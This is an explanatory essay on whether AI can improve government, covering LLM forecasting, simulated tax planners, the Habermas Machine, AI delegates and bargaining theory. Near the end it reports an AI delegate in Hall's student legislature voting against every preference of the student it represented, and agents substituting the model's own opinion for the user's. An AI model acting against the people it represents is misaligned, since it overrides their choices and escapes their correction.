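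*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used short essays that British children born in 1958 had written at age 11. Together, the essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data accounted for 38 per cent of the differences in how far the children later went in education. That is twice the best score for grades in the Challenge, though the outcome was different and probably more stable than one term's marks.

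A government often doesn't need to predict individual lives. If 10,000 pupils each have a 10 per cent chance of leaving school early, about 1,000 will leave, usually give or take 60, even if nobody can tell which ones. This assumes the risks are independent, but a recession could push many pupils out at once. A minister needs to know how the total would change under a different policy.

### Language models as experimental subjects

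In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict this kind of change. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show different messages to different groups and compare their answers. The team gave GPT-4 the same messages and had it answer as a varied sample of Americans. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That was at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that had not yet been published, so the model can't simply have remembered those results.

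However, GPT-4 generally overestimated the size of the effects, and it was less accurate on a further set of very large studies, some of which took place outside surveys. The lower accuracy makes sense, because a survey experiment measures how people answer a question a few minutes after reading a short text, and language models are trained extensively on continuing texts. Their training provides much less information about what a new curriculum does to a class over three years.

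Models can also stand in for particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model then answered a long social survey as each person. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and the model matched their answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own. So if somebody repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the model would typically get about 68 per cent right.

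A larger test the following year was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins' responses with those of the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's response and the twin's was only about 0.2. The twins were barely more accurate than a model given no information about the individual.

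AI-simulated survey answers can match a population's average opinions but misrepresent how those opinions differ between groups. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer questions about political groups as if it were various real respondents to an American election survey. The average answers were close to the real ones, but individual answers varied too little. When the researchers estimated how opinions depended on characteristics such as age and party, 48 per cent of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and about a third of these pointed in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different results three months later. Newer models may well do better, but a government that relied on a simulated survey could get national opinion right and still be wrong about who would object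 to a policy.

### Forecasting political events

Human experts have set a low standard for political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did at least as well as the experts. He later found that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently much better.

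Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores 0.04, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. In early 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a system that searched the news and scored 0.179 on questions from forecasting websites, compared with 0.149 for the sites' human crowds.

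The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests models and people on questions about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025 a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with many questions on current politics.

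AI will probably soon forecast political events better than nearly all people, if it doesn't already. But a model that forecasts well may still give bad policy advice. If cities tend to hire more police when crime is rising, a model could correctly predict higher crime in cities that hire police, even if the extra officers reduce it. Good advice depends on what would have happened without the new officers, which nobody can observe. The historical record therefore provides plenty of feedback on forecasts but very little on policy advice.

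### Searching for a tax policy

Researchers can test policies on a simulated society instead of waiting for results from the real world. *The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, did this for income tax. Its society had four workers on a small map, who could gather wood and stone, trade them, or build houses for coins. Some workers earned more per house than others. Each worker's score rose with coins and fell with effort, and an extra coin added less to a rich worker's score than to a poor worker's.

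A separate program, the planner, set tax rates for seven income brackets and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner both learned by reinforcement learning, as the workers repeatedly played through ten tax years and the planner adjusted the rates. The planner's score was total income multiplied by equality, which ran from 0 if one worker had everything to 1 if all had the same. The invented incomes below show how the score works.

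| | Incomes after tax | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.33 | 67 |
| **Redistributive tax** | 25, 30, 35, 70 | 160 | 0.71 | 113 |

The planner would choose the tax even though it makes the society a fifth poorer, because Zheng and colleagues gave it a goal other than maximising total income. Choosing that goal was a moral decision, which they made before the search began.

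The workers who earned most per house came to specialise in building, and the others in selling them materials. Some learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income. The planner eventually found tax rates that scored 16 per cent better than those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

Zheng and colleagues then had more than 100 people play a simplified version of the game for real money. With human players, the AI's rates no longer beat the Saez formula on the planner's own score for balancing income and equality. The two did about equally well, though the AI's rates did better on another measure that gave more weight to the poor. This was a reasonable result for rates designed without any human data. But even in a simple game, the best policy for the simulated workers was not clearly the best for people, and a real economy differs from the game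 far more than the human players differed from the simulated ones.

Later projects have made the simulated people more lifelike. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the simple workers with up to 100 language models, each with an occupation and income drawn to match American census figures. Another language model proposed tax rates, which again beat the Saez formula. But all the workers were simulated, and they may share the faults that Bisbee and colleagues found in simulated voters.

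*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) uses simulation to compare central planning with planning by several separate centres. The simulation fixes in advance how much of each input a product needs, so nobody in it can invent a new product. The paper acknowledges that its planners do not yet face a problem of discovery, so it does not test the part of Hayek's argument that is hardest for computers to deal with.

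### When people react to the policy

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data may break down when a government tries to use them, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. This is known as the Lucas critique. His best-known example was the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation was higher.

Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent, the data will show 5 per cent unemployment when inflation was 2 per cent, and 3 per cent unemployment when inflation was 6 per cent. A government might conclude that it can hold unemployment at 3 per cent by keeping inflation at 6 per cent. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, they will build it into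 wages and prices, and unemployment will return to 5 per cent. A model could fit all the past data perfectly and still wrongly predict that the policy would work. More data from the same period would not help, because nobody expected 6 per cent inflation then.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and know, then work out how they would behave under the new policy. The AI Economist does something similar. Its simulated workers learn new behaviour whenever the tax rates change, which exposed the trick of alternating incomes. It remains uncertain whether real people want the same things as the simulated workers, and whether real taxpayers, who can also use AI to look for loopholes, will find ones that the simulated workers missed.

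A public forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose 10,000 drivers are thinking of using a bridge, and one driver stays away for every two cars in the official forecast. If officials predict 10,000 cars, only 5,000 will turn up. But if they predict 6,667, about 3,333 will stay away and the forecast will be right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. But if every driver comes when the forecast is 5,000 or less and stays away when it is higher, no public forecast can be right.

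People's reactions therefore do not make prediction impossible. A better model could learn how drivers respond to a forecast, especially if officials publish one every day and see the result. Officials cannot run repeated daily trials like this with a new constitution.

### Events with few precedents

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large AI models are usually least accurate on situations that are rare or absent in their training data. Training rewards good performance on average, and rare cases hardly affect the average. In government, rare cases such as coups, bank runs and pandemics may matter more than everything else.

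A country that has gone 80 years without a coup may still be at risk of one. If the risk were 3.7 per cent a year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without a coup. On that record alone, the chance of a coup in the next twenty years could be close to zero or as high as 53 per cent. A cleverer model can't narrow that range by counting alone. It can use evidence from other countries, or about how loyal the army is, but that requires judging how far those cases and causes apply to this country.

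Governments sometimes make the shortage worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites an argument by Yang (2026) that authoritarian states suppress protests that could have provided data for training a model to predict unrest. Their surveillance may collect enormous amounts of data about people who have learned to hide what they think.

### Using AI to run more trials

AI could help governments by making experiments on real people cheaper, even if it doesn't replace them. If Nelson is right that know-how grows fastest where people can test it, cheaper experiments might improve policy more than a better simulation would.

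Even weak predictions can make a trial a little more precise. Researchers can compare each participant's result with a prediction made before the trial, which removes some of the ordinary variation between people. If the prediction scores 0.19 on the Fragile Families scale, a trial needs 19 per cent fewer participants for the same precision, so the school trial that needed 8,700 pupils would need about 7,000. If the prediction scored 0.5, as predictions based on pupils' recent test results sometimes do, the trial would need 4,350.

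Models can also choose what to test. A tax office might have 100 ideas for a letter to people who pay late but only enough money to try ten. GPT-4's record on survey experiments suggests that a model could pick ten promising ones, because a letter is a short text, like the treatments in those experiments. If the model is wrong, the office will find out from the trial before it sends the letter to everyone. Models could also interview participants in their own languages and sort their answers, which used to take paid staff many weeks.

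These savings are greatest for small changes with quick results. School reforms would still take years to judge, and a new national pension system would still be nearly impossible to trial. If officials recorded a model's prediction before each real trial and compared it with the result, they would gradually learn which kinds of policy the model predicts well. They could then reserve their most expensive trials for the other kinds.

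## Can AI help people who disagree make decisions together?

People who want different things will still disagree about a policy even if they have a perfect forecast of its effects. Suppose a town council is considering closing the high street to cars. Residents need to know how this would affect shops and traffic, and the council needs to know what residents want and why. Somebody has to draft a plan that many residents can accept, and somebody has to speak for the majority who will never come to a meeting. Researchers are trying to use AI for all four jobs, and the most careful experiments with real people so far have tested drafting.

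### The Habermas Machine

A mediator sometimes talks to each side privately, then proposes something everyone might accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built mainly at Google DeepMind, that does this in writing. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

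A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short opinion. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose which drafts the group will see. No voting rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, so the researchers had to decide what mattered most, and they picked a rule under which nearly identical drafts don't split the vote.

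The members then rank the statements themselves, and each privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, which the group also ranks. Finally, everyone chooses between the top-ranked original statement and the top-ranked revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Participants preferred the revision about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so Tessler and colleagues showed 50 more groups two kinds of revision, one written with their criticisms and one without. The groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used their criticisms.

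### Did it bring people together?

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one random member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The other members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for their greater length (126 words on average, against 105). The machine did modestly better than amateurs in a test that left out the criticism stage, and a professional mediator might have done better. However, the machine took only seconds, and newer language models are much more capable than the one it used.

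Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after mediation, which is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five groups. In 75 other groups, people only read and rated one another's opinions, and agreement did not rise. It did seem to rise in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the benefit may come from private mediation, whether by a person or a machine.

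The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as those of the majority. A computer analysis of the texts suggests that minority opinions, which made up 29 per cent of the total, had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revisions. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

In a final test, the researchers had a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discuss nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. On five of the questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups.

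| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce the number of people in prison** | 60% | 75% |
| **Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter** | 39% | 51% |
| **Encourage national pride** | 42% | 57% |
| **Raise the minimum wage** | 77% | 85% |
| **Reach net zero emissions** | 75% | 80% |

The evidence that opinions shifted is strongest for prisons and asylum. No one changed their view on Brexit. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but they questioned people immediately after the sessions, so the new opinions may not have lasted. Participants also heard no expert evidence, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a shared mistake can end with a well-written statement that repeats it.

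Nothing depended on the result, either, so the experiments can't show how well the method would work on people with something to gain. If a statement were about to become law, a landlord or a trade union would have reason to hold out for better terms. Participants might also learn to exaggerate their opinions to move the statement closer to what they want, just as a resident can exaggerate a preferred speed limit when the town adopts the average.

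### Is agreement the right goal?

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a good group statement can describe a disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by several of the same researchers, suggests statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would let a later vote or negotiation focus on Y. That seems a better use of the system than seeking unanimity. But its designers trained it to write statements that win approval, so it will describe a disagreement clearly only if the group approves of statements that do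 so.

Other critics think that the format leaves out much of what makes discussion valuable. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it gives people a secondary role, and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. Participants never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues accept that this removed the chance to build relationships. This loss matters most to people who must live with the decision. The fishers of Alanya could settle infractions over coffee because they knew one another, and a well-drafted statement would not have built that familiarity.

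Participants may also have trusted the statements because they mistakenly thought the machine was objective. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an argument by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that people may think this because they don't realise how much depends on the designers' choices, such as the voting rule. Researchers could check this by telling some groups that a person had written the machine's statements.

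Elsewhere, people may trust AI too little. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the British results with a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it. But they were judging the idea without having seen what such a system could write.

### Do vague statements win?

A statement could win approval by being so vague that everyone reads it their own way. Politicians have long used this trick, and it can cause trouble later. In 1995 Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for sovereignty on a question whose wording left real doubt about what a "Yes" would mean.

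In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) examined whether the trick works. They count a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would allow in particular cases. For instance, a rule against students using AI for homework doesn't make clear whether a student may have an AI quiz her on the course. The researchers had language models play about 30 people with different backgrounds and judge dozens of such cases for each statement.

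They applied the measure to the Habermas Machine's statements, using groups that had started out divided. Vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, but about as many people disagreed with them. In four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short proposals, vaguer proposals were no better at attracting support from both camps.

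This is mildly reassuring, but a clear statement can still commit nobody to anything, and the measure is rough. When Dong and colleagues compared the simulated judges with real people on 20 university speech policies, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.48. They didn't make this comparison for the Habermas Machine's statements.

### Five statements instead of one

On some subjects, any single statement would leave out many people's views. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to produce a short list of statements that together represent a population, with a mathematical guarantee of fairness.

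Suppose 100 people are divided among five statements, with 20 assigned to each. The guarantee, which Fish and colleagues call *balanced justified representation*, protects any group of at least 20 people. If there is some possible statement that every member of the group would rate at least 6 out of 7, then at least one member must be assigned a statement they rate at least 6. The same holds for any other rating.

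To achieve this, a computer scores each candidate statement by the lowest rating it would get from the 20 people who like it best, and chooses the statement with the highest score. It assigns that statement to those 20 people, sets them aside and repeats the search with everyone who is left. Suppose a group of 20 would all give some statement a 6. At the start of the round in which the first of them is assigned, all 20 are still available, so the computer could choose their statement. The statement it does choose must therefore score at least 6, which means that everyone assigned to it, including the group's first member, would rate it at least 6.

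The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those on a ballot. But it is fairly weak, since it can be met even when 19 of the 20 do worse than they might have, and it does not cover a group of 19. Fish and colleagues show that some stronger versions are impossible to satisfy. The proof also assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), proves that the guarantee holds approximately when the model is approximately right.

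Fish and colleagues tried the method on American opinions about abortion. They drew five statements from the written views of 100 people and showed them to 100 others. Of the second group, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is an impressive summary of public opinion on such a bitter subject, but it isn't a decision, because a legislature can't enact five incompatible statements at once.

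### What governments have tried

Governments have so far used AI mostly to find out what people think. In early 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents on Pol.is what they wanted for the next 25 years, and used Google's AI to sort and summarise the answers. Nearly 8,000 people took part, equal to about a tenth of the city's population. They proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, and more than half of the ideas won at least 80 per cent approval.

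That is far more participation than a public meeting attracts, but the participants were self-selected and voted on each idea separately. A resident could approve of better parks, more doctors and lower taxes without having to rank them. Voting this way is good for finding ideas that nearly everyone likes, but it shows little about what people would give up to get them.

The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts the public's written answers to official consultations into themes. In 2025, according to the government, it took about two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. These figures show how much labour the tool saved, but nobody yet knows whether it helps ministers make better decisions.

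A consultation affects the law only if somebody in power acts on it. One of the Pol.is discussions that Dong and colleagues analysed was about how Taiwan should regulate ride-hailing apps. It was part of an official process whose organisers aimed to advise on the rules, and it contributed to later legislation.

### Hall's plan for political superintelligence

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposes a more ambitious programme in *Building Political Superintelligence*, published in his newsletter, Free Systems. He would use AI to help citizens and governments understand politics and act on what they learn. He divides the work into three layers.

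| Layer | What AI would do | A problem Hall has found |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Inform voters and officials | In Japan, models steered left-wing voters to the Communist Party, apparently because its website was easy for them to read |
| **Representation** | Act as each citizen's tireless delegate | Small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal flipped a model's voting advice |
| **Governance** | Operate under rules that make it answer to citizens | AI companies write their models' "constitutions" and can rewrite them at will |

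The historical evidence is strongest for the information layer, since members of Congress worked harder where local newspapers covered them. Hall thinks AI delegates could go further by watching school board meetings, claiming benefits and suggesting how to vote. He accepts that many political problems come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo".

Hall regards the governance layer as the hardest. If a citizen told her delegate to file a complaint against the company that makes the model it runs on, she couldn't be sure it was doing its best. He wants delegates to owe their users something like the duty a trustee owes a client, with technical checks that would reveal a breach. He suggests a company could promise to accept outside review once its competitors do the same. Hall advises Meta and the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm a16z, both of which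 have a stake in such rules.

### Can an AI delegate stand in for a citizen?

*Training AI To Govern For Us*, published by Poets&Quants for Execs, describes Hall's test of the idea in a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates. The students voted on ten real shareholder proposals, then each taught an AI agent their views without being told it would have to predict those votes. On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

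Two agents got all ten right. One student had asked her agent for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his to argue with him. With only two cases, their success may be luck, but it makes sense that an agent learns more from hard questions than easy ones.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) examines a public website where agents discuss issues for their users. Agents that wrote from a general profile of the user produced more similar opinions than agents that had first interviewed the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had a substantial profile of their user, and across the website longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions from interviews were available for comparison, but the pattern suggests that without an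 interview an agent may give the model's opinion instead of the user's, even when it has plenty of information about the user. Interviews help, but they take up time that the agent is supposed to save the user.

Users could correct anything said in their name, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A town that counted the views of such delegates could report wide participation even if hardly any residents had thought about the question.

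Low and colleagues also compared ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement. Two AI models rated how well each statement represented the agents and how useful it would be to a policymaker. The website's method, in which agents write and rank statements, was the most representative but produced rather general text. Telling a model to be specific produced the most usable statements. One judge rated these as much less representative, while the other rated them as nearly as representative, so it isn't clear how much agreement a group must give up to get a usable plan.

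### Agents that govern themselves

A delegate also has to deal with other delegates. In an earlier experiment, Hall gave a group of Claude agents different goals and a fixed pool of tokens to share in each session. The pool was too small to meet every goal, so they had to compromise, and Hall encouraged them to design a constitution as they went along. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent nearly all their meetings debating procedural amendments and passed almost nothing of substance. They also expressed concern that they had created loopholes they could no longer track.

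Hall concludes that a workable system of government won't emerge among agents by itself. His result may also depend partly on the instructions, because agents told only to divide the tokens might have written fewer rules. The choice of model matters too. Fortune (2026) reports that in simulated towns, agents running on Gemini committed 683 crimes in 15 days, while those running on GPT-5-mini committed two but lasted only a week because they neglected their survival.

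The students' agents later met in a legislature, where they could pay one another for votes. Many agents paid others that were already going to vote the way they wanted. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason, and the rules did not allow the student to stop it.

AI agents have managed simpler tasks. At an event described by the Cosmos Institute, they spent a community fund on behalf of the people they represented, paying for 3D-printing supplies, a trauma-imaging study and a deliberately strange bucket hat, among other things. They also suggested 572 introductions between participants, who accepted 147. Bad suggestions do less harm here than in lawmaking, where a bad law binds everyone, because people can simply decline an introduction.

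When AI agents simulate a group of people, their agreement is a poor guide to what those people would have agreed on. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. Under the fairest comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their agreement did not indicate that their answer was right. The study didn't test political disputes, but a council that replaced a public meeting with agents could easily overestimate how much residents agree.

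### Shulman's case for AI advisers

The researcher Carl Shulman expects the largest gains to come from AI advice. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that AI should make the most difference to mental work, which officials, journalists and voters all do. His main example was Covid-19, which cost more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, the average cost is $100 billion a year, so governments should have been willing to spend tens of billions a year to prevent one.

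In Shulman's account, good AI advisers would have helped at every stage of the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the first cases, because bad news could hurt their careers. A trusted AI's advice would have given them an excuse to raise the alarm. In Washington, an AI adviser could have told the president that the public health agency was holding up testing, and which rules were delaying vaccine trials. Politicians feared being blamed for paying in advance for vaccines that might not work. If everyone had known that an honest AI recommended the purchase, politicians would have risked more blame by refusing than by buying.

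Human experts gave some of this advice in 2020, and governments often ignored it, so Shulman's case depends on AI advice being more credible than theirs. He expects leaders to trust advisers that their own allies have built or checked. He also thinks honest systems made by rival camps would largely agree about the facts, so that a Republican's AI and a Democrat's AI would both confirm that vaccines save lives. If he is right, AI could settle many disputes that seem to be about values but rest on factual mistakes.

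An AI adviser that helps a leader win elections improves policy only if good policy wins votes. Shulman acknowledged that an opposition party can gain by causing a failure for which voters will blame the government. He replied that voters would have advisers too, and that politicians would behave differently if even 5 per cent of voters switched sides on good evidence. This is plausible in a close election, but those voters would have to ask their advisers and believe the answers.

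They would have good reason to be careful. Shulman gave the example of asking ChatGPT how the government should regulate its maker, OpenAI. If the answer favours the company, the user can't tell whether it is good advice. Outsiders could test an AI adviser on questions whose answers later become known, such as forecasts, but a good record of forecasting elections and epidemics wouldn't prove that it was honest about its maker.

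People may also not want honest advice. Shulman noted that few would buy a service that promised to lie to them, but that many choose news that flatters their side. Someone certain of a religion or a party could ask an AI to protect that belief from doubt, and a government could require its officials to use an AI designed to make them loyal. Shulman's best guess was still that AI will lead most people towards the truth on questions of fact.

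Some disagreements would remain even with good advice and mediation. If the council closes the high street, a disabled resident may lose the only easy way to reach the chemist, while children gain a safe place to play. Both sides could have excellent advisers, accept the same traffic forecast and approve a statement that describes each other's position fairly. A good mediator might find a plan that suits both, such as letting cars in until ten in the morning, but otherwise the council still has to vote.

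## Can AI help rivals reach agreements and keep them?

A council's vote settles the dispute over the high street because the losing side will obey it. Two governments that both claim a province have no vote or court above them, so they can only bargain or fight. Wars destroy lives and wealth that a bargain would have saved, yet they keep happening. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops two clear-headed governments from finding a settlement that both would prefer to war. His answers also apply to lawsuits and to races between companies, and help show which obstacles AI could remove.

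### Why there is nearly always a deal to be had

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning it, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins. On average A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and B gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If they don't fight, they can share the whole prize, so both do better under any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. That range is 0.2 wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

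This assumes that the rivals can divide the prize. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. But governments can usually add money or another issue to the bargain, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Fearon therefore doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars.

He also sets aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war or let other people bear them. He thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice, so war could continue even if AI removed every obstacle in his theory.

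### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A now believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A expects 0.7 from fighting and won't accept less. B expects 0.4 and won't let A have more than 0.6, so no split satisfies both. With the same costs, this happens whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than 0.2.

The rivals could try sharing what they know, since two rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. But each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

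Sometimes a government can't tell a rival the truth without weakening its own position. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia would easily beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, but explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

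A government can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Such signals can also make war more likely, because a government that has mobilised in public finds it harder to back down.

### A promise that A can't make

A deal can also fail when nobody is hiding anything, if one party can't credibly promise to keep it. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. His model has no final period, but three periods are enough to show how the problem works.

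Suppose A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 in each of three periods. The winner of a war keeps the prize to the end, and fighting reduces B's payoff by 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period, but both sides know it will then rise to 0.95. If B fights now, it gets 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.1 on average. If B waits, fighting over the last two periods would bring it 0.05 × 2 − 0.1 = 0, so A can then take everything without B resisting. B attacks in the first period because peace is worth at most 1.0 to it, even if A gives it the whole prize in that period.

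A gets 1.7 on average from this war. If they had split every period 60–40, A would have had 1.8 and B 1.2. A would promise that split, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this.

Fearon sees something similar in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have bound itself to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. He doesn't think this fear alone caused the war.

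A could keep the peace by giving B something else now, worth a little more than 0.1, because B could hold on to it whatever A did later. Rising powers in European history sometimes let their neighbours make matching territorial gains, which Fearon interprets as compensation of this kind.

### What AI could offer

Researchers have proposed AI tools to address each of these obstacles, as well as the difficulty of negotiating among thousands of people, which Fearon's two rivals don't face.

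| Obstacle | What AI might provide | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Too many parties** | Agents that haggle for everyone | Agreement on who starts with which rights |
| **Secrets and bluffs** | Checks that reveal an answer but not the evidence | Proof that the evidence is genuine |
| **Secret cheating** | Cheap, constant monitoring | Permission to monitor |
| **Promises nobody can enforce** | Automatic penalties | Power over a party that refuses to pay |

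The middle column contains mostly technical problems. For example, engineers could agree on a test of whether a monitor catches cheating. The last column is mostly about rights and power, except for proving that evidence is genuine, which is partly an engineering problem.

### Haggling by the thousand

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluting factory and its neighbours could settle their differences without a regulator. Either the neighbours would pay the factory to stop, or the factory would pay them to put up with the smoke. Economists call the costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them *transaction costs*, and in practice they are usually too high for such a deal.

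Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to cut transaction costs drastically. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the example of a parent whose child has asthma. The parent's agent quotes delivery trucks a high price for entering the street, and a truck's agent either pays or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour is in labour, every agent drops its price to clear the way. Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

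Easier bargaining doesn't stop people from holding out for more. Suppose a developer would gain $150,000 from a building that needs the consent of ten homeowners. Nine would accept $10,000 each and one needs $30,000, so $120,000 would be enough. But if the developer pays each owner whatever they ask, everyone has a reason to ask for more. Krier suggests a club in which members privately state their minimum and all receive the same price. That removes most of the temptation to overstate it, but the common price would have to be $30,000, or $300,000 in total, and the project would fail. Faster negotiators can't remove this problem, which is related to Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on trade between one buyer and one seller.

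Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim. At 1 per cent, someone who blocks a project by valuing their home at $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would also drive out people who love their street and have little cash.

The agents also need a starting allocation of rights. If residents have a right to quiet, the nightclub pays them, and if the club has a right to make noise, they pay the club. Krier calls the allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality" and leaves it to democratic politics. He adds that a poor farmer may sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs money, even if clean air matters more to him than the price reflects.

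Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to greatly reduce transaction costs in digital markets but also to cause congestion. This is already happening in hiring, where AI can write a tailored application in seconds, so employers receive far more applications and learn less from each.

Two governments on the brink of war can easily afford negotiators, so Coasean bargaining matters most for large groups of people and only slightly for Fearon's problem of why states fight when a deal would leave both better off.

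### How well do AI agents bargain?

Experiments suggest that old problems of negotiation, such as bluffing, persist when AI agents do the bargaining. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Federico Bianchi and colleagues had language models trade goods and haggle over prices. Agents that pretended to be desperate did about 20 per cent better against GPT-4, though newer models may be harder to fool.

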